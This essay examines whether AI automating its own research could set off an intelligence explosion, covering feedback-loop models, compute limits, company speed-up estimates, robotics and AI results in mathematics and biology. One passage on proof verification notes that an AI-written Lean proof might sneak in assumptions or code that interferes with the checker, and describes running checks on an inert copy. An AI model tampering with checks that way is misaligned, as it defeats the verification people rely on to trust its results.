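Training time still limits how fast AI research can speed itself up. A training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers cannot make it finish immediately. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, although it is unclear how far this can go. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why this delay matters. He calculates how much of an improvement passes on to the next generation of AI, using a number like an epidemic's reproduction number. If the number is 1.5, each improvement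 leads to one 1.5 times as large, but only after the company has built and started using the new model. With a six-month cycle, the effect could grow at most about 2.25-fold in a year, however many AI researchers the company had.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is now too weak to sustain itself, while Chan and colleagues find that it could lead to an explosion once AI does all the research. At that stage, Chan and colleagues assume, a 1% gain in software adds 1% to research effort. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it now adds at most about 0.56%. If r is 1.4, each 1% gain leads to a further gain of about 0.8% today and 1.4% after full automation. The comparison is only approximate, because r counts research labour alone while Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing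 power used in experiments. Chan and colleagues cite the other paper and agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, though they think gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

Millions of AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Experiments already use most research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to the final training of models it released.

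Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether more researchers can make up for a lack of experiments by looking at how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power varied with the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

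Better algorithms would not necessarily solve this problem, even though they reduce the compute needed for a given experiment. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, and then doubles its algorithmic efficiency. It could repeat its old experiments with half the compute. But it would also use the new algorithms to train a more capable model on the same number of chips, and would want to test ideas at that model's scale. It would have twice as many AI researchers but could still run only ten large experiments a month.

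Chan and colleagues reply that researchers may not need such large experiments. They can already train a series of very small models and use the results to predict how a much larger one will perform. AI researchers might get better at this, or find improvements that need fewer experiments. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers may not find out until they run the large test.

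A separate objection concerns improvements that help only at a large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains to the rest.

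This matters because forecasters usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of extra computing power from the total improvement in AI. They multiply efficiency A by training computing power T, which assumes that doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, in which capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips. If reality is anything like this, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips than in estimates from historical data.

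They accept Gundlach and colleagues' finding but explain it differently. AI companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work well at a large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that made better use of the chips they had, as university laboratories already do to some extent. AI systems might then keep improving themselves on fixed hardware, although researchers would have to change direction first.

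Both explanations fit the record because the supply of chips grew throughout the period. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could settle part of the dispute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. They admit this would be expensive and propose a cheaper test, in which companies ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

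The supply of chips will probably keep growing for some time. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This second feedback loop is slower because it depends on factories, power stations and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

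### What the companies have measured

In August 2026, Claude completed 26% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. If that work took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only about 1.35, by Amdahl's law. But Claude also helps people with most of the rest, and 26% of the work may not be 26% of the time.

The same month, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of Anthropic's report, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR later used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's main indicators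 implied a factor of 1.97.

By November the evidence for a doubling was stronger. METR independently estimated that the speed-up was about twofold, and was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the change to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The speed-up surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5, which it later raised to 1.7. METR's estimate was higher still because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. People who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change in pace.

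There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, so narrow skills such as coding may have improved faster than broader ones. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.

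ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the company's decision to redact so much of METR's evidence. He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

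Even if progress has doubled, the loop may not sustain itself. A loop that returned 0.56% for every 1% would eventually more than double the pace while remaining well below the threshold. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion from his own model, in which fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvements to build on themselves. A company could also cross the threshold unnoticed, because the extra speed would be small at first. He adds that companies learning from each other could cross it together even if none could alone, so a study of one company might miss it.

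Employees' own estimates suggest a much stronger effect than the benchmarks do. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold gain over 16 ECI points would just meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition, but the internal model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain would be spread over more points. The recent doubling would meet the condition if the new model scored no more than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. METR regards these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort in informal polls, and making individual employees faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled,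 which is hard to reconcile with twelvefold productivity unless most of the gain is lost while people wait for experiments and training runs.

According to Naam, the length of the real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, would have predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

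Naam and METR could both be right, because they measure different things. An assistant that handles many short tasks can make a research team much faster without completing a long project alone. But being limited to short tasks would matter more for a forecast of full automation, since people would still have to plan the research and combine the results.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an intelligence explosion is close. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. Their model suggests ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research is like mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He expects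 persistence and a wide search to uncover many easy improvements. But checking a new training method, unlike checking a proof, may require a costly experiment.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from continuing over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then measure the productivity gain per point directly and see whether it was approaching 15%.

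## Testing whether faster AI reaches the rest of the world

If Anthropic's research goes about twice as fast as before, its next models will arrive sooner. A cancer laboratory gains only if those models are better at its work. AI could improve quickly at making training runs cheaper but slowly at choosing which protein to study, so a forecaster can't assume that medicine or economic growth will speed up as much as AI research.

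### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. A model that wrote better training code every month but never got better at planning an animal study would keep helping to improve AI, but medical researchers would notice little change.

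They admit that the division is too clean. Fast progress would more plausibly cover most tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. They think old mathematical puzzles may be solved and advances in computational chemistry may lead to new materials, while messier fields move slowly.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has an extra term when it concerns broad capabilities:

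strength of the loops in AI research + superelasticity > 1

The first part measures how much a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements, after allowing for discoveries getting harder. The passthrough is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The superelasticity measures how the passthrough changes as algorithms improve, and it is negative if the passthrough shrinks.

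Suppose the loops have a strength of 1.2. Each 1% gain in efficiency then makes efficiency grow 0.2% faster. If the same gain shrinks the passthrough by 0.3%, broad capabilities grow about 0.1% more slowly. The sum, 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, is below the threshold. AI would get better at improving AI at an accelerating pace, but its usefulness elsewhere would rise more and more slowly.

The passthrough could shrink because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a lack of data holds back more practical skills. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity for AI capabilities as a whole is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the index's benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so it could miss a widening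 gap between optimisation and practical skills.

Narrow progress might also suddenly become broad. An AI system searching for ways to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or keeps learning while people use it. Hospital staff could then teach the system their work, even if its developers had never collected data on hospitals.

### Growth spurts that stall

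AI research itself may speed up only in spurts if AI can't improve every part of it. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall algorithmic efficiency, and each fraction is the computing power that a process uses. Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, and AI can improve only the second. Initially, each process uses half a unit of computing power, so overall efficiency is 1.

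| Improvement in the second process | A₁ | A₂ | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 10 times | 2 | 20 | 0.550 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 2 | 200 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement makes the whole system 82% more efficient, but the next adds only 9%. A company that extrapolated from the first improvement would expect explosive progress just before progress stalled. By then its human researchers would matter more than they did at the start. If they doubled the efficiency of the first process, overall efficiency would rise from 1.98 to 3.92 at the bottom of the table, compared with 1 to 1.33 at the top.

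A spurt can also end when a process reaches its limit. If the low-level programs that run on a chip already use 50% of its capacity, nobody can improve them more than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in reducing the cost of running a finished model, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. The recent doubling at Anthropic could be such a spurt or the start of something longer, and a year of benchmark scores is not enough to tell which.

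### Two routes to a breakthrough

On the first route, companies automate AI research, use it to build systems far more capable than people, and apply those systems to science. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, defends the early steps. The first AI able to take over AI development fully could lead to dramatically more advanced systems within months, even on fixed computing power, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

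Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but they concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. People would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. The last step, from superhuman AI to new technology, could therefore be slow even if all the earlier steps were fast.

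In the second route, firms first pay for AI that does ordinary work, such as handling invoices or customer complaints. The revenue and data help AI companies build better models, which take on more jobs. Science speeds up late, as part of a general automation of the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for this route in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

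American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that to private and public research. About half of the growth came from capital, such as more and better machines. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so they expect AI to add far more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research.

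They also think a scientist's job is harder to automate than it looks. They considered 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from an American survey of occupations, and judged that AI could do only 6 by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising doses and manufacturing procedures, was among those 6. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have taken over many other, more routine jobs.

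These arguments are strong on economic growth but weaker on cures. A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply to Epoch AI, points out that a cure for cancer would probably be worth far more to humanity than its economic value. The list of tasks also uses a narrow test, which planning a study did not pass, although much of that work happens at a desk and an AI agent that can use a computer might do it.

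The reply argues that companies may automate AI research before other office work. Researchers' high salaries would justify using AI even while it was expensive to run. A research programme can benefit from one brilliant idea among many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to avoid mistakes every time. AI companies have years of records of their own work to train on, and regulators place few limits on how they do that work. According to the reply, broad automation may contribute more to growth, but automated AI research is likely to come first and matter more for national power.

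The evidence so far better fits the order given in the reply. AI companies have handed much of their research to AI, while in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 9 in 10 of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. But a recent change might not show up in a three-year average. Erdil and Barnett's prediction was also about AI taking over research completely, which has not happened yet.

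The two routes would have different early signs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill warn that AI progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that developers will neglect their public models' other skills for a year or two because their best staff will be working on AI research. A teacher might see little change and then a great deal at once. Erdil and Barnett instead expect several disruptive waves of automation before any explosive progress in medicine.

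| | AI research first | Broad automation first |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sign | Models improve faster inside AI companies | Revenue from ordinary office work rises and many people lose jobs |
| Computing power | Progress accelerates even if the supply of chips grows slowly | Progress follows the supply of chips |
| Public experience | Little change, then abrupt change | Years of visible disruption |
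| Medical breakthroughs | After AI far surpasses human researchers | After AI has taken over much routine work |

Economic growth is a poor early sign of either route, partly because official statistics can understate it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that American growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the statistics leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States.

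### Feedback through revenue and chips

The first route requires software to improve greatly without many more chips, which Erdil and Barnett doubt is possible. They note that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and say that a similar figure for AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. The substitution formula supports this, since if research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and the elasticity is 0.7, unlimited thinking raises output only about fivefold. But the figure comes from manufacturing and may not apply to AI research.

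More chips would relieve the shortage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI could help to design better chips, and a chip production loop, in which it could help to manufacture more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements backed by qualitative explanations. Chip production, which Forethought considers the most likely to sustain acceleration, also depends most on building factories.

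Loops that are too weak to sustain themselves can do so together. When Cunningham and colleagues include the wider economy, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three parts:

software loop + training compute and data bought with extra output + research compute bought with extra output > 1

If the software loop's strength were 0.56, as Anthropic's staff survey implies, and the other two parts were 0.3 and 0.2 (both invented numbers), the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate. To replace the invented numbers, economists would have to estimate five more elasticities, including how much economic output rises as AI improves. The sum also leaves out how much longer the loops through hardware take than the software loop.

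In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate such a network, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a "singularity" within six years, meaning that growth in the model rises without limit, which is impossible in a real economy. The simulation is simple and assumes full automation, which companies are still trying to achieve. It therefore shows how little automation in other sectors might be needed alongside automated software research, but doesn't predict when such growth would happen.

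Money already flows through the loop from AI to chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that their budgets come largely from investors who expect much more revenue later. Spending can therefore grow faster than AI's usefulness, and it can stop if investors lose confidence. Even confident investors would eventually run short of money. If AI spending started at 1% of national output and tripled every year while the economy stayed the same size, it would exceed total output within five years.

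### Robots and factories

The slowest loop is in the physical economy, where AI controls robots that build more robots, factories and power stations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast industry could expand if machines did all the work and everything produced went into further growth. He used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

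Assuming 2017 production methods and no new science, Binder found that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Growth is much slower today because a new factory is of little use without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

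The start would be slower, since the world has few of the necessary robots or machine tools. Binder thinks that if AGI arrived today, overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

He answers the weak-links argument by saying that people could do whatever machines could not. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but a displaced accountant would need years of training to repair the machines that make advanced chips.

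In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought describe a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that copy themselves, and finally builds things with atomic precision. They discuss a case in which physical output doubles every week. At that rate, output would grow more than four quadrillion-fold in a year, so limits on natural resources would stop this growth long before then. The final stage also depends on technology that nobody has.

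*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from existing factories and suppliers. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most could do little useful work. The main obstacle to making many more is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers took the world's entire reducer output, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, and typically two years or more elsewhere.

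If robots became useful enough to cause a rush of orders at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Binder's figure covers every kind of robot, while Denain and Rivière consider only humanoids, assume that people run the factories, and leave out robots that build robots.

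An older review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine objections to explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be. Binder thinks regulation would only delay the growth, because some country would allow the robots and become much richer.

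Fast industrial growth might not produce cures. The output in Binder's fastest case is machinery, materials and energy, and he says his result doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors. A country could double its steel production every year while its hospitals still waited for the results of the same clinical trials.

### Power, memory and data centres

Even the loop from revenue to chips has physical limits. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most advanced models. If each agent worked around the clock and matched a person hour for hour, that would equal about 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours a week. This would be an enormous research workforce, but much smaller than the world's labour force.

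The same memory could run billions of agents using efficient open models, so the shortage limits the best models more than AI in general. The price of a given level of performance has also dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory that can't afford a leading model this year may be able to afford a model that good next year.

Data centres also need land, electricity and the consent of nearby residents. American developers have cancelled $85 billion of data centre projects in the past three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist. Epoch AI judged in its 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, that the growth in chips, energy, data and investment could continue until 2030. It named shortages of chips or energy, tighter regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

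### Laboratories without people

Robots that do experiments could connect faster AI to medicine more directly than general industrial growth would. Robots have done some kinds of experiments for years. In 2009 researchers in Wales described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them. It could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, and a technician only had to bring supplies and remove waste. But each experiment could last up to five days, because the yeast needed time to grow.

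Adam worked with one organism and a fixed set of equipment. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, spent 17 days mixing, heating and analysing powders, and its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new. They said the mistake arose partly because the automated analysis had misread the measurements. A laboratory that automates the handling of materials can still need an expert to judge the results.

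Medical research involves more varied manual work than either example. A technician may dissect an animal in the morning, notice in the afternoon that a culture looks unhealthy, and repair a blocked tube before going home. Binder explains that industrial robot arms have long had enough strength and precision for skilled work, but engineers had to program each movement in advance. AI control is starting to change that, and robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. If such robots learn to follow an unfamiliar laboratory procedure from written instructions, researchers could automate experiments they do only a few times.

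Such a laboratory could run many more experiments at once, but the cells in each would still need time to grow. Suppose that in one round of research, cells take three weeks to grow and people take one week to prepare samples and analyse results. If robots and AI cut that week to a day, the round would shorten only from 28 days to 22.

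## Checking the estimate against AI's record in science

Mathematicians can check some proofs overnight, while biologists may wait weeks for a result and doctors years. AI has produced results in several of these fields, so a forecaster can compare how quickly each field has put them to use.

### Mathematics, where checking is fast

In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two sets differ slightly because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected 43. The improvement is still real, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unusable, the early score would have meant solving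 less than a tenth of the rest.

Open problems are harder, because nobody knows the answer or whether current methods can find it. In a test on 68 open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved 2 within a fixed budget. OpenAI later gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and in October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group came from a different problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

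A success rate of 3% or 9% would be unworkable for most laboratories, but it is workable in mathematics because a failed attempt wastes only a few hours of computing, whereas a failed animal study can waste a year. The average result in the October release took about as much computing as running ChatGPT Pro for three hours. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that the tokens (the units of text a model processes) for ten results on long-standing problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total.

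Mathematicians still have to separate the good proofs from the bad ones, which used to take a lot of expert time. When OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A proof in Lean avoids much of this work because a computer checks every step, but until recently few people had the patience to write one. Cook calls the process "excruciatingly tedious" in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. AI can now do the translation too, so checking has sped up along with discovery.

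OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at that point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations do allow it for a fluid that starts at rest, if a smooth outside force acts on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem statement permits such a force.

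About 10,000 agents worked together on the proof. They finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI's staff steered the search by asking some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups.

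### What mathematicians had accepted by December 2026

The proof checker Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem if the code states a slightly easier problem than the one mathematicians care about. An AI-written proof might also add an unproved assumption or include code that interferes with the checking.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did well on all these points. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. They ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not affect the checkers. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

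Navier–Stokes is less settled, although OpenAI published its Lean proof on the first day. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news in September that the problem had "apparently been settled". In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the Riemann proof as "found and formally verified" but still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, citing BBC News, reports that people have not yet checked OpenAI's proof to the same level of confidence.

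A separate claim covers the case with no outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper on it. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they did not include a file of numerical data that others need to check a key step.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Computer check | Acceptance by mathematicians |
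|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Certified within a day by the Lean and Mathlib communities | Accepted as correct, but nobody fully understands the proof |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 8 September | Lean proof published by OpenAI | "Apparently" settled, with human checking incomplete |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | 20 November | Full check impossible in late November because data were missing | None yet |
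| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Many of the proofs are in Lean, but not all | Varies by paper |

The October manuscripts included an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a person who had done the same would have instantly won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The full proof followed about six weeks later.

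### AlphaFold and the research that followed

AlphaFold is a better guide to biology because researchers have had six years to use it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape by experiment could take months or years. In November 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which programs predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered about 90 comparable with experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured in half a century.

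The contest was well suited to AI because decades of experiments had produced a large public collection of protein shapes to learn from, and the judges already had the answers. AlphaFold 2 mostly solved the problem of predicting the stable shape of a single protein. It did not show how the protein moves, how its shape changes when a drug attaches, or whether blocking it would help a patient.

AlphaFold seems to have helped researchers. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group whose analysis Google DeepMind cites, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of this difference may arise because active laboratories tend to adopt new tools first. If the effect is real, better predictions led to more experiments instead of replacing them. Tom Terwilliger and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2023. They compared AlphaFold's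 predictions with experimental data, found that even some high-confidence parts did not match, and advised treating the predictions as hypotheses.

Research on fertilisation shows how a prediction can lead to a discovery. Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used a version of AlphaFold to look for proteins that might join two known proteins on the surface of sperm, and it predicted a third, Tmem81. The researchers then removed its gene from zebrafish and mice and found that the males were infertile, a result they published in 2024. AlphaFold had reduced a long list of candidates to one worth testing, but the researchers still had to breed the animals to test it.

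Studies of drug design are more mixed. Felix Wong and colleagues used AlphaFold structures to predict which of 296 proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* each of 218 antibacterial compounds would attach to. Their average score was 0.48, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Structures from experiments did about as badly, so the weakness was in predicting how a compound attaches, not in the protein structures. Jiankun Lyu and colleagues had more success in 2024. They searched very large collections of molecules for ones that would attach to two human proteins, and AlphaFold structures led to about as many working molecules as experimental structures did.

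Finding a molecule that attaches to a protein is an early step in making a drug. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes about the industry, argued in 2022 that a lack of protein structures did not generally slow drug discovery. Chemists had often found drugs without knowing the shape of the target protein, and many drugs fail because the target turns out not to matter in the disease or the molecule harms patients. If a company spends 12 years on a drug, including one year finding the structure, and AlphaFold predicts that structure instantly, the project goes only 9% faster.

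This doesn't prove that AlphaFold will have little effect on medicine. A company that chose a target in 2022 because of an AlphaFold structure would normally still be testing the drug in 2026. Later systems, including AlphaFold 3 in 2024, also predict how proteins attach to other molecules. But a forecaster would have been wrong to conclude in 2020, when AI had largely solved a 50-year-old problem, that a wave of new medicines would follow within five years.

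### Who discovered the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and biologists have turned several into laboratory tools, including the one used in CRISPR. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had a different account. The group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

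Claude might have noticed something the Copenhagen researchers had missed, or it might have put into words a conclusion they had almost reached. A forecast depends on how much later the discovery would have come without Claude. That could be a few weeks if the group needed only one more experiment, or years if it was stuck. Either way, timing the discovery from the day someone opened a conversation with Claude would leave out four years of laboratory work.

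Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the same question without the group's findings and seeing how far it got. The group could also publish its dated notes of what it knew before it consulted Claude. Neither would be perfect, because a model may have learned from related papers during training, but both would be better than relying on the memories of people who have an interest in the answer.

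Mathematicians have had a similar dispute, even though they can check the finished proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge released AI-assisted results on related fluid equations hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen it. In its announcement, the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI also made a firmer statement, saying an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way.

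A rumour also affected the timing, because OpenAI started its effort after hearing that someone else had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Knowing that a problem can be solved justifies spending millions of dollars on computing. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Verifying such a proof by computer doesn't show how much of the work each of them did.

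### Tests of whole research projects

Companies choose which discoveries to announce, so failures are easy to miss. Researchers who set the tasks in advance can report both successes and failures. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving AI agents research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

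Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for both projects. The people who had written the original papers assessed the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. Still, agents can carry out a study much more reliably than they can decide what would make it convincing, which fits METR's finding that AI could not design a useful evaluation of other AI systems.

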